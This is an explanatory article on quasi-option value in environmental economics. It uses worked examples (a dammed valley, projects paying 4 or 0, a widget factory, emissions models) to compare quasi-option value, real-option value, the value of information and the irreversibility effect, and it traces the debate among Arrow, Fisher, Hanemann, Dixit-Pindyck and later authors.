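# Quasi-option value and the case for favoring reversible policies

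## Irreversible choices when more will be known later

In environmental economics, quasi-option value is what a decision-maker gains from being able to use later information if it does not take an irreversible step now. A choice is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would involve a cost or delay large enough to matter to the decision. Economists developed the concept in the 1970s for projects such as dams and roads, which can permanently destroy a natural area. Quasi-option value makes precise the common intuition that a government unsure of a policy's effects should lean toward a policy it can reverse.

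The standard example is a wild valley where a public agency could build a hydroelectric dam now or build the same dam in ten years. Once the valley is flooded, nobody can restore it. The agency can estimate the value of the electricity fairly well, but it knows much less about the value of the valley's species, fishing and scenery to people decades from now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the similar example of a forest that farmers could clear, where crop yields are easy to predict but the value of the intact forest is not.

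### The now-or-never test

Suppose the agency estimates the dam's benefits, after building costs, at $10 million over the next ten years and $100 million after that. The $10 million is also net of what visitors would lose in the first decade. After that decade, the wild valley will turn out to be worth either $160 million or $40 million, with equal probability, so its expected value (the probability-weighted average) is $100 million.

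All these figures are in today's terms. A benefit next year is worth less than the same benefit now because money received now can earn a return in the meantime. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is today's value of one unit of benefit received next period. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, β is about 0.95, and an analyst multiplies a benefit two years away by β twice.

The usual test of a project is its net present value (NPV), the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now rather than never, with later amounts discounted. Damming the valley now brings $110 million but costs society the valley, which has an expected value of $100 million. The NPV is therefore $10 million, so the agency builds under the usual rule.

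But the agency can also leave the valley alone for ten years, find out what it is worth, and then decide. If the valley is worth $160 million, the agency keeps it. If it is worth $40 million, the agency builds the dam and collects the later $100 million. The expected value of this plan is $130 million, which is $20 million more than damming now, so building the dam today would be a mistake even if it passes the now-or-never test.

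Half the time the valley turns out to be worth $60 million less than the dam, and the now-or-never test wrongly counts that gain as a benefit of building today, even though an agency that waits can collect it later. Building today adds only $10 million of early benefits, and it carries an even chance of destroying a valley worth $60 million more than the dam, an expected loss of $30 million. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule for business investment: a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

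### The smallest example

The arithmetic is easier to see in a simpler project that costs 1 to build. Its benefits, valued as of the date of building, are equally likely to be 2 or 0. One period from now, everyone will know which, whether or not the project has been built.

Building now has an NPV of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 0. If the choice is to build now or never, the decision-maker has no reason to prefer building to doing nothing.

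Now suppose the decision-maker waits one period. If the news is bad, they don't build and get 0. If the news is good, they pay 1 and receive 2, for a gain of 1. That gain arrives one period later, so it is worth β today. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × β + ½ × 0 = β/2. If β is 0.95, that is 0.475, nearly half the project's cost, even though building had seemed no better or worse than not building.

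The β/2 combines two effects. Waiting removes an even chance of losing 1, which adds ½. It also postpones an even chance of gaining 1, which subtracts ½ × (1 − β), or 0.025 here. The loss from delay is small in this example because it consists only of one period's discounting. It would be larger for a project that did a lot of good in its first period.

The result depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the expectation of learning. If any one of these is missing, learning gives no reason to wait.

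Without uncertainty, the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting. A project certain to yield 1 nets 0 at either date. One certain to yield 2 nets 1 if built now and β if built later, so the decision-maker should build it at once.

Without learning, the decision-maker faces the same gamble next period as today, with the same NPV of 0. Delay then gains nothing, as the OECD chapter points out. Waiting is also useless unless the news could change the decision. If the possible yields were 3 and 1.5, building would be worthwhile in both cases, so there would be no reason to wait to find out which.

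Suppose that a decision-maker who builds now and then gets bad news can dismantle the project and recover the full cost of 1. Building now is then worth −1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × β = β/2, the same as waiting. The information is as useful as before, but the decision-maker can act on it whether or not they have already built. More generally, Mäler (2002) argues in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that when reversal is complete and free, an analyst can leave the prospect of better information out of today's decision.

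### How economists reached the result

The theory grew out of a dispute over whether a power company should dam Hells Canyon on the Snake River, the deepest gorge in North America. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, analyzed the decision using expected values and did not allow for learning. They argued from foreseeable trends. Better power plants elsewhere would steadily reduce the advantage of hydroelectricity, while rising incomes and population would make unspoiled wilderness more valuable. A dam built for today's conditions would still be there after those conditions changed.

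The adjustment reversed the result. A conventional analysis put the dam's annual benefit at about $2.9 million, roughly three times the first-year benefit of $895,000 from the fishing and hunting that Fisher and colleagues could put a price on. When they let both benefits change over time, at a discount rate of 9 percent, preservation needed a first-year benefit of only about $80,000 to match the dam, one-eleventh of what they had measured. So permanence can count against a project even when nobody expects to learn anything. Fisher and colleagues suspected that uncertainty would strengthen the case for preservation, but left the question for later work.

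Two years later, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined the choice between developing and preserving a wilderness area when development is permanent and its environmental costs are uncertain. According to Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, they showed that preservation gains an extra value, which they named quasi-option value, once the decision-maker recognizes that the true benefits of preservation may become known. Mäler presents their argument as a decision tree much like the valley example above. In that setting, with two periods and an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of information can change the decision from developing to preserving, but never the reverse.

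Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in the same year. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average, and then treats that average as certain, will make irreversible decisions too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had treated averages this way.

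None of this depends on a dislike of risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or 0, while a risk-neutral person is indifferent between them. The β/2 above came from plain averaging, so it holds for the risk-neutral too. Fisher traces the result to a mathematical fact known as Jensen's inequality, which in this case has a simple form:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the uncertain payoffs of two options, E means the expected value, and max means the larger of two values. The left side is the expected payoff if the decision-maker learns the payoffs before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff if they have to choose knowing only the averages. For the valley after its first decade, the left side is $130 million and the right side is $100 million.

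Mäler also shows that when a large population shares a project's gains and losses, each person's share of the risk can be so small that the government has almost no reason to be risk-averse. Even then, the government would still have reason to wait.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time only runs forward, so the word alone is a poor guide to policy. Few choices are absolutely irreversible, and the relevant considerations for a decision are how much reversal would cost, how long it would take and how likely it is to succeed.

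Fisher and colleagues already allowed for some reversal in 1972. People can pay to restore a place, as they have with some former coal mines, or leave it to revert to the wild. Neither would do much to undo the losses that Fisher and colleagues had in mind, such as a flooded canyon, an extinct species or an old-growth redwood forest. Natural reversion, where it happens at all, may also be far slower than people would want. The OECD chapter gives an intermediate case, in which a second forest can grow on cleared land and look much like the one that farmers cut down but have a different ecology.

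The 2-or-0 project makes these degrees measurable. In the table, the decision-maker builds now, gets bad news after one period and tries to recover the cost of 1. β is 0.95, and the failed project does no harm while it stands.

| What the decision-maker can recover after bad news | Advantage of waiting over building now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.475 |
| Half the cost, at once | 0.238 |
| The full cost, with a 50 percent chance of success | 0.238 |
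| The full cost, after ten more periods | 0.191 |
| The full cost, at once and for certain | 0 |

If a later government could fully repeal a policy, but only after ten years, the policy has about 40 percent of the disadvantage of a permanent one, and more if it does damage in the meantime.

Often nobody knows in advance whether a change will be reversible. Mäler analyzes an agency that chooses how much of a resource to develop and assigns some probability to the change being permanent. As that probability rises, the best amount of development falls from what it would be if the change were certainly reversible to what it would be if the change were certainly permanent, so the agency has reason to hold back even without proof of permanence.

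Graham-Tomasi reports a definition of flexibility, from the economists Jones and Ostroy, that lets a decision-maker rank two policies even when neither is fully reversible. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given sum spent on switching, the decision-maker can reach a wider set of new positions from it. Perfect irreversibility is the extreme case, in which no action can change what happens next.

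### Decision markets and futarchy

Every calculation above needs an estimate of what each choice will bring. One way to get it is a decision market, a set of betting markets in which traders bet on an outcome under each available decision. Suppose that officials will publish an index of national welfare ten years from now, and that traders can buy a contract paying $1 for each point on the index. In one market the contract holds only if the government adopts the dam, and in the other only if the government rejects it. If the prices settle at $62 and $60, traders expect the dam to add two points. If the government then adopts the dam, the operator cancels and refunds all trades in the rejection market, and the adoption contracts pay out when the index appears. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes to run a government this way. Voters, through their elected representatives, would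 define the measure of welfare, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson 2013) works through thirty-three design issues. The prices can be wrong, for instance when information that affects the decision arrives after trading. For an irreversible project, the comparison also depends on whether traders expect rejection to be final. The $60 includes the value of waiting only if they expect a government that rejects the dam today to reconsider it in ten years.

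## Quasi-option value and the other values of waiting

The $20 million that the dam agency gained by waiting combines the value of what it would learn with the cost of going without the dam for ten years. Economists measure these effects separately, but the measures have similar names and are easy to confuse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes them with a two-period model.

### A two-period model

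A decision-maker chooses in the first of two periods whether to carry out an irreversible project, such as damming a valley or building a factory with no resale value. If they wait, they can still carry it out in the second period. Between the periods they learn an uncertain fact, θ, such as how much the wild valley is worth.

Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 if the project is in place in the first and second periods, respectively, and 0 if it is not. Irreversibility means that x₂ must be 1 if x₁ is 1. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, with u₂ expressed in present-value terms. Second-period welfare depends on x₁ as well as x₂ because a project begun in the second period can have different costs and benefits from one already running.

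Traeger compares three people who face this choice. The first sees it as now or never. The second knows they can postpone the project but expects no news, so they may as well decide today what to do in the second period. The third expects to learn θ before the second period begins. All three put the same value on acting now, because it leaves nothing more to decide, and they disagree only about the value of not acting now.

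| Choice and expectation | Value today | Valley example, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | V(act) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] | 110 |
| Hold back, now or never | V(never) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] | 100 |
| Hold back, can postpone, no news | V(postpone) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 100 |
| Hold back, can postpone, will learn θ | V(learn) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 130 |

In the last two rows, max means the larger of the values for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The last row takes this maximum before averaging over θ, which by Jensen's inequality can't give a lower value than averaging first. Being able to postpone also can't be worse than having to choose now or never, since a person who can act later doesn't have to.

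Four measures follow from these values:

- NPV = V(act) − V(never).
- Simple option value (SOV) = V(postpone) − V(never). This is the gain from being able to act later rather than never, when nothing new will be learned.
- Quasi-option value (QOV) = V(learn) − V(postpone). Both values assume that the decision-maker holds back now.
- Real-option value = max{V(act), V(learn)} − max{V(act), V(never)}. This is the gain from being free to act now or later, with learning, over having to choose now or never.

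Real-option value comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats a chance to invest like a financial call option, which gives its owner the right but not the obligation to buy an asset at a set price.

For the valley, the NPV is $10 million, SOV is zero, QOV is $30 million and real-option value is $20 million. SOV is zero because, on average, a dam built in ten years is worth exactly as much as the valley it would destroy. QOV is $10 million larger than real-option value because QOV leaves out the early benefits the agency gives up by waiting.

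### Why quasi-option value is not the whole premium

A decision-maker who expects to learn should act now only if V(act) is greater than V(learn). Subtracting V(never) from both sides turns the left side into the NPV and the right side into V(learn) − V(never), which is the sum of QOV and SOV. Acting now is therefore best only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

If the NPV is smaller than the sum on the right, waiting is better, and if they are equal, the timing makes no difference. That sum is the irreversibility premium, the amount by which the NPV must exceed zero before acting now is better than waiting.

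The test for acting now should include SOV as well as QOV, because a decision-maker who puts off a good project can still carry it out later for a somewhat smaller gain. An analyst who requires only that the NPV exceed QOV treats the whole NPV as lost by waiting, and will sometimes recommend acting too soon. SOV is zero only when the project, judged on averages, would not be worth starting in the second period.

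The rule can also be written as a comparison between information and delay. Waiting is best if

QOV > NPV − SOV

The right side is what the decision-maker would lose by postponing the project if no news were coming.

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) made this comparison for a remote mountain tract in Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. Plant breeders might use the plant to develop a cheaper crop, but only if the tract survives. Under partly hypothetical assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the tract and $0.76 billion from preserving it. A planner who expected to learn nothing new would plan to develop the tract eventually, and would start at once if development had any advantage in the first period. They put QOV at $328 million, so a planner who expects to learn more should start at once only if the first-period advantage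 is greater than that.

### A project that pays 4 or 0

Traeger's second example shows why the rule needs both terms. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability, with the payoff again valued at the date of building. Without the project, welfare is zero.

The NPV of building now is −1 + ½ × 4 = 1. A decision-maker who postpones the project and then builds without news gets the same expected gain one period later, so SOV is β. One who waits for the news builds only if the payoff is 4, which is worth ½ × β × 3 = 1.5β. QOV is the difference, 1.5β − β = β/2.

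Waiting is best if 1.5β > 1, that is, if β > 2/3. Neither part of the premium would justify waiting by itself, since β and β/2 are both less than 1.

With β = 0.9, SOV is 0.9 and QOV is 0.45. Their sum, the premium, is 1.35, which exceeds the NPV of 1, so the decision-maker should wait. Waiting without learning anything would reduce the value by 0.1, but the information adds 0.45, for a net gain of 0.35.

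With β = 0.6, SOV is 0.6 and QOV is 0.3. The premium is only 0.9, so the decision-maker should build now. Delay would lose 0.4 in value, and the information would be worth 0.3.

At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a β of 0.9 corresponds to a wait of about two years and a β of 0.6 to a wait of about ten and a half. The break-even wait is a little over eight years. If the news would take longer than that to arrive, it isn't worth waiting for, even though the project has an even chance of losing its entire cost.

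The table adds the 2-or-0 project from the previous section and a weaker one that pays 1.5 or 0.

| Payoff | β | NPV | SOV | QOV | Premium (QOV + SOV) | Real-option value | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or 0 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | Wait |
| 2 or 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 4 or 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 4 or 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | Build |

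The 1.5-or-0 project fails even the now-or-never test, so rejecting it today doesn't require option theory. Its QOV of 0.225 is a reason to reconsider it next period rather than reject it permanently.

QOV is 0.45 for both the 2-or-0 and the 4-or-0 project, even though the latter is much better. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) explains why. QOV equals the smaller of the expected gain from building after good news and the expected loss avoided by not building after bad news. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9, these are 1.35 and 0.45. A planner who postponed that project and heard nothing would build it anyway, so news helps only by preventing the loss. For the 1.5-or-0 project, the planner would not build without news, so news helps only by revealing a gain. QOV is therefore largest for projects that look finely balanced, and a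 high QOV does not indicate whether a project is good or bad.

### The older option value

Fisher explains that he and Arrow put "quasi" in the name to avoid confusion with a different option value that economists were already debating. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traces that older idea to the economist Burton Weisbrod. In 1964 Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay, and closes the park if that income doesn't cover the costs. But many other people may be willing to pay something to keep the chance of a future visit, including some who will never go. The owner has no way to charge them, so the park may close even though it is worth more than it costs.

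Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman made this precise in 1971 by defining option value as the option price minus expected consumer surplus. The option price is the most that someone would pay to keep the park available, whether or not they end up visiting. Consumer surplus is the value of a visit minus its price, and its expected value allows for the chance that the person won't want to visit. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded that option value is positive for risk-averse people who are unsure whether they will want to visit. Richard Schmalensee in 1972 and Peter Bohm in 1975 showed that it can also be negative.

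It is easy to construct examples in which option value is positive and others in which it is negative. Suppose a risk-averse person has an income of $100,000, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. They have an even chance of needing a local hospital, and going without it would then be as bad as losing $20,000. The hospital's expected benefit is $10,000, but they would pay up to about $10,600 to keep it open because it protects them from a loss. The difference, about $600, is their option value.

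Suppose the same person will earn either $100,000 or $40,000, with equal probability, and would visit a park only if they earned the higher amount, in which case the visit would be worth $20,000 to them. The expected benefit is again $10,000, but they would have to pay the option price even if they earned $40,000 and had no use for the park. They would pay only about $5,200, so their option value is about −$4,800.

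QOV has none of this ambiguity. It does not depend on risk aversion, and it cannot be negative because a person who receives information is free to ignore it. It requires that information arrive before a later decision, whereas Weisbrod's park would have its option value even if nobody learned anything before the owner had to close it. Mäler finds a link between the two values in one special case. If people expect information and pay for the option out of a present income they already know, the older option value cannot be negative either.

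### The value of information

QOV also resembles a standard quantity in decision theory, the value of information. This is how much better off a decision-maker would be if they could count on learning θ before the second period:

Value of information = max{V(act), V(learn)} − max{V(act), V(postpone)}

The difference from QOV is that this decision-maker remains free to act now. QOV compares the same two states of knowledge for someone who has already held back, so Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a conditional value of information. They compare the measures in each possible case:

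- If the decision-maker would hold back with or without the news, the measures are equal. Both are 0.225 for the 1.5-or-0 project.
- If they would act now without the news but wait to get it, the value of information is smaller. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9, a decision-maker who expects no news builds now and gets 1, not the 0.9 they would get by postponing. The news therefore adds 0.35, while QOV is 0.45.
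- If they would act now in any case, the value of information is zero. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.6, the project is already standing when the news arrives. QOV is still 0.3.

Anyone who would wait when expecting no news would also wait when expecting some, so the value of information is a lower bound on QOV. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, established this bound for all-or-nothing choices and cautioned that some of his conclusions change when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop.

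The distinction matters to an agency deciding how much to pay for a study. If the agency would otherwise have built at once, QOV overstates what the study is worth to it. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that an analyst could measure QOV by asking a planner what they would pay for better information. The analyst has to tell the planner to assume that the site is undeveloped and will stay that way until the information arrives. Otherwise, the planner's answer would be the ordinary value of information.

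*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* rejects Hanemann's bound because real-option value can be larger than QOV. It can be, but the bound concerns the value of information, which is a different quantity. Real-option value is the gain over having to choose now or never, while the value of information is the gain over being able to postpone without news. Suppose that the 4-or-0 project would cost 3 today but only 1 next period, with β = 0.9. Building now has an NPV of −1 and waiting for the news is worth 1.35, so real-option value is 1.35, while QOV is still 0.45. Most of the 1.35 comes from the fall in cost, which the decision-maker could exploit without learning anything. The value of information is 0.45, so the bound holds.

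### Whether the environmental and financial measures coincide

Hanemann noted in 1989 that QOV differs from the option value in Bernanke's work on business investment. But in 1997, after Dixit and Pindyck's book appeared, Fisher argued that their measure and QOV were formally equivalent. This seemed important because equivalence would have given environmental economists what Fisher called a "license" to use the much larger literature on financial options.

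Fisher rewrote real-option value in terms of preserving or developing a piece of land. Dixit and Pindyck compare acting now with doing nothing, but Fisher pointed out that an agency that leaves land alone today can still develop it later. He therefore used V(postpone) where they had used the value of never acting:

max{V(act), V(learn)} − max{V(act), V(postpone)}

Fisher then canceled V(act) from both parts, which left V(learn) − V(postpone), or QOV. That step is valid only if holding back is best both with and without news. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9, his original expression is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, while V(learn) − V(postpone) is 0.45. That expression is the ordinary value of information, which he and Hanemann had distinguished from QOV eight years earlier.

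Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, identified the error and split real-option value into two parts:

Real-option value = QOV + pure postponement value

The pure postponement value, V(postpone) − V(act) = SOV − NPV, is what the decision-maker would gain by moving the project from the first period to the second if no news were coming. It is often negative, so it is not an option value. The split holds when acting now is better than never acting, but waiting for news is better than both.

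Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory example shows the difference. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. Widgets sell for 200 today, and from the next period on they will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 percent per period. Building now is worth 600, committing now to build next period is worth 545, and waiting to see the new price before deciding is worth 773. QOV is the difference between the last two values, about 227. Postponing the factory loses 200 in sales but saves 145 by deferring the cost, so the pure postponement value is about −55. Real-option value is the difference between waiting to see the price and building now, which is 173.

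Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, traced the disagreement to what a planner would do if they expected no new information. Fisher had in mind a planner who would leave the land alone for now, a natural starting point for conservation. Mensink and Requate had in mind an investor who would build at once, as the widget maker would. For that investor, real-option value is smaller than QOV. For Fisher's planner, the two measures are equal, but only if both calculations put the same value on not acting today. The project whose cost falls from 3 to 1 does not meet this condition, because never building is worth 0 and postponing is worth 0.9.

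Traeger then gave a general relation. If waiting is best, real-option value equals QOV + SOV, minus the NPV if the NPV is positive. If acting now is best, real-option value is zero. Real-option value and QOV are therefore equal for projects that are not worth building at either date without news, such as the 1.5-or-0 and 2-or-0 projects. They generally differ for projects that already look worth building, the ones where the prospect of learning can change today's decision. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* reports that Fisher conceded in a one-page reply in 2005 that the two are equal only in special cases.

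That paper goes further and recommends dropping QOV from applied work, arguing that it ignores current benefits. If the widget maker could earn an extra 200 in the first period, building now would be worth 800, more than waiting. Real-option value would fall from 173 to zero, but QOV would stay at 227. An analyst can correct for this by adding SOV, but the paper argues that the sum is just the value of waiting.

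The objection holds against anyone who uses QOV alone. Real-option value also gives the simpler rule, which is to wait if it is positive and otherwise apply the usual NPV test. Traeger agrees that real-option value is the more direct guide to a decision, but finds QOV and SOV more useful for showing what the decision-maker is trading off.

That detail is useful when the news may not arrive. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9, real-option value is 0.35 if the news is certain to arrive, but that figure alone doesn't show how much depends on the news. The separate measures show that delay costs 0.1 whether or not the decision-maker learns anything, and that the information is worth 0.45 if it arrives. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of learning the payoff exceeds 0.1/0.45, or about 22 percent.

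## When the prospect of learning justifies holding back

The irreversibility effect is economists' name for the claim that anyone who expects to learn more should commit less today. The claim is true for an all-or-nothing project such as the dam. Although QOV is never negative, the claim can be false when the decision-maker also chooses the size of the commitment, such as how many acres to clear or how much carbon dioxide to emit.

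### The value of news at each size of commitment

Let x₁ now be the amount committed today, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Let p be the decision-maker's beliefs, a list of the probabilities of each possible θ. The most they can expect from the second period is

W(x₁, p) = max E_p[u₂(x₁, x₂, θ)]

E_p is the average under beliefs p, and the maximum is over every x₂ that is at least as large as x₁. News that arrives between the periods changes beliefs from today's p₀ to some new p. For someone who has committed x₁, that news is worth

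I(x₁) = E[W(x₁, p)] − W(x₁, p₀)

I(0) is QOV, and I(x₁) can't be negative for any x₁, for the same reason that QOV can't. But the prospect of news is a reason to commit less only if I(x₁) falls as the commitment grows. If I(x₁) rises, it is a reason to commit more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a similar condition, that the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility.

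With an all-or-nothing choice, a full commitment leaves nothing to decide, so the value of news after it, I(1), is zero, and the prospect of news can only favor holding back. Epstein (1980) proves this in a few lines in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* and calls it trivial. But a partial commitment leaves something to decide, and news may be worth more after a large commitment than after a small one.

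### Epstein's condition

Epstein found a general test. It uses the slope of W with respect to x₁, which is the amount that one more unit of commitment today adds to second-period welfare:

- If ∂W/∂x₁ is concave in p, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂W/∂x₁ is convex in p, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.

In the statistician David Blackwell's sense, one source of information is better than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it. Better information spreads out the beliefs a person may end up with, but their average is still the prior belief, p₀. If the value of one more unit of commitment is a concave function of those beliefs, its average falls as they spread out, by Jensen's inequality, so the decision-maker commits less.

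The effect holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave any part of an area of farmland but can't turn highway back into farms. If the news makes the planner want more highway, they would have paved the last of today's acres anyway, so paving it early doesn't change second-period welfare. If the news makes them want less highway, they can't undo the paving. The slope of W is therefore the smaller of zero and the expected second-period gain from that acre, and this minimum is a concave function of p. The prospect of news affects how much to pave today only if the news might make the planner regret having paved so much.

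This result requires second-period welfare to depend only on how much highway exists then, not on when the planner built it (economists call such payoffs separable). The result also requires an absolute ban on reversal. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) replaced the ban in Arrow and Fisher's forest problem with an adjustment cost that rises smoothly. The direction of the effect then depended on the third derivative of the cost function, which an agency is unlikely to know. Few policies are absolutely irreversible, so this seriously limits the general claim.

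Even with separable payoffs and an absolute ban, the irreversibility effect can fail. Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, showed that it holds in this setting if the total expected payoff is strictly quasi-concave in today's choice, which roughly means it has a single peak. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reproduce Freixas and Laffont's example of a failure. An owner decides how much of a resource to keep, and can use up more of it later but never restore it. As the amount kept increases, the benefit rises steadily in one state of the world but rises and falls in waves in the other.

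An owner who will learn the state can reach the top of a wave with a modest stock, so a larger stock helps them only in the steady state. An owner who will learn nothing must choose one amount for both states, and a larger stock can also help them climb the next wave. In the example, the owner who expects to learn nothing keeps about 13 percent more of the resource.

### Learning and greenhouse gases

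Epstein's condition can also fail to give an answer. If the slope of W is neither concave nor convex in p, better information may raise or lower the best commitment, depending on the initial beliefs and the kind of news. Several economists had argued that the irreversibility effect called for deeper cuts in emissions while scientists were still learning about the damage they cause. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that W has such a slope even in the simplest model of global warming, so Epstein's analysis could not settle the question. They derived a different sufficient condition.

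A small example of this kind of model shows how the prospect of learning can justify holding back in some cases but not in others. Society emits a today and b later, and b can't be negative because emissions can't be removed. Later emissions bring a benefit of b − b²/2, which is greatest at b = 1. The damage is θ(a + b)²/2, where θ is uncertain and has two equally likely values. Society maximizes expected benefits minus expected damage.

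| Benefit of today's emissions | Possible values of θ | Best a if no news will come | Best a if θ will be known before b is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − a²/2 | 0 or 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2a − a²/2 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the first case, a society that expects no news emits a third of a unit in each period. One that expects to learn θ emits half a unit today, then a full unit if emissions turn out to be harmless and nothing if they are harmful. Low emissions today hedge against high damage, and a society that will know the damage in time to respond needs less of a hedge. The news is worth more to a society that has emitted more, about 0.19 after half a unit compared with 0.15 after a third.

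In the second case, emissions today are so useful that a society that expects no news about the damage emits a full unit now and plans to emit nothing later. If the damage turns out to be high, it would like to remove some of those emissions but can't. The prospect of finding this out is a reason to emit slightly less today. In this model, the prospect of news never raises today's emissions if society would otherwise plan to emit nothing later.

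The slope of W is convex in p over the range of beliefs where later emissions are positive, but it has a concave kink where they reach zero. Because the slope is neither convex nor concave overall, Epstein's test is inconclusive.

In Salanié and Treich's interpretation, the prospect of learning favors decisions today that would make later mistakes more damaging, because a person who expects to be well informed expects to make fewer of them. Sometimes that means holding back, but in the first emissions case it means emitting more.

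Applied studies of climate policy have often found that learning favors emitting more now. In a working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it expects better information. Karp and Zhang (2005) proved the same in *Regulation with Anticipated Learning about Environmental Damages* for a model in which abatement costs and damages are linear-quadratic, as in the example above. When they calibrated the model to global warming, anticipated learning significantly reduced first-period abatement.

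These findings depend heavily on the mathematical form of the cost and damage functions. Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises emissions when the functions are quadratic, but show that it has no effect with certain logarithmic functions and lowers emissions with certain square-root functions. Analysts often choose quadratic functions because they are easy to solve.

Permanent damage is still a reason to limit emissions, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts it as part of expected damage. In the first case above, the society that expects news emits only half of what it would if it knew that emissions were harmless. The irreversibility effect concerns only the further adjustment for learning.

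### Prudence and risk aversion

The emissions example assumes that society cares only about average outcomes. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a society that dislikes risk. It examines whether economic theory supports the precautionary principle, which it interprets as a rule that society should do more to prevent a possible harm today if it expects scientists to learn more about that harm.

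In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ today and c₂ later, and a fraction δ of today's consumption stays harmful. Each harmful unit costs θ units of later consumption. Society maximizes

u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − θ(δc₁ + c₂))]

where u and v measure satisfaction in the two periods, and c₂ is chosen after some news about θ. The answer depends on two properties of v:

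- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly a person dislikes risk. It determines how much they would pay to avoid a small gamble.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a person saves in response to risk. A prudent person saves more when their future income becomes less certain.

Better information has two opposing effects on consumption today. It lets society choose later consumption, c₂, more efficiently, so society expects to be better off in the future and has less reason to sacrifice now. The strength of this wealth effect depends on A. But better information also makes c₂ depend more on what society learns, so c₂ is more variable as seen from today. A prudent society responds by consuming less of the risky good now, and the strength of this precautionary effect depends on P.

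Gollier and colleagues showed that the precautionary effect is the larger one only if

P ≥ 2A

This condition is necessary and sufficient in the version of the model without an irreversibility constraint if θ has only two possible values or the risk is small. It is also necessary and sufficient for a standard family of utility functions that includes the logarithmic and power functions. For any utility function outside that family, better information lowers today's consumption in some problems and raises it in others.

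The condition is easy to check for power utility, v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is a constant called relative risk aversion. Differentiating three times gives

v′ = c^(−γ), v″ = −γc^(−γ−1), v‴ = γ(γ + 1)c^(−γ−2)

so A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The condition P ≥ 2A becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. With γ = 0.5, which is square-root utility, better science calls for more prevention today. With γ = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, it makes no difference. With γ = 2, it calls for less prevention today.

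This is a demanding condition. Gollier and colleagues note that statistical estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and a value of around 30 would be needed to explain why stocks have returned so much more than bonds. They also suggest that logarithmic utility may explain why learning hardly mattered in some well-known climate models.

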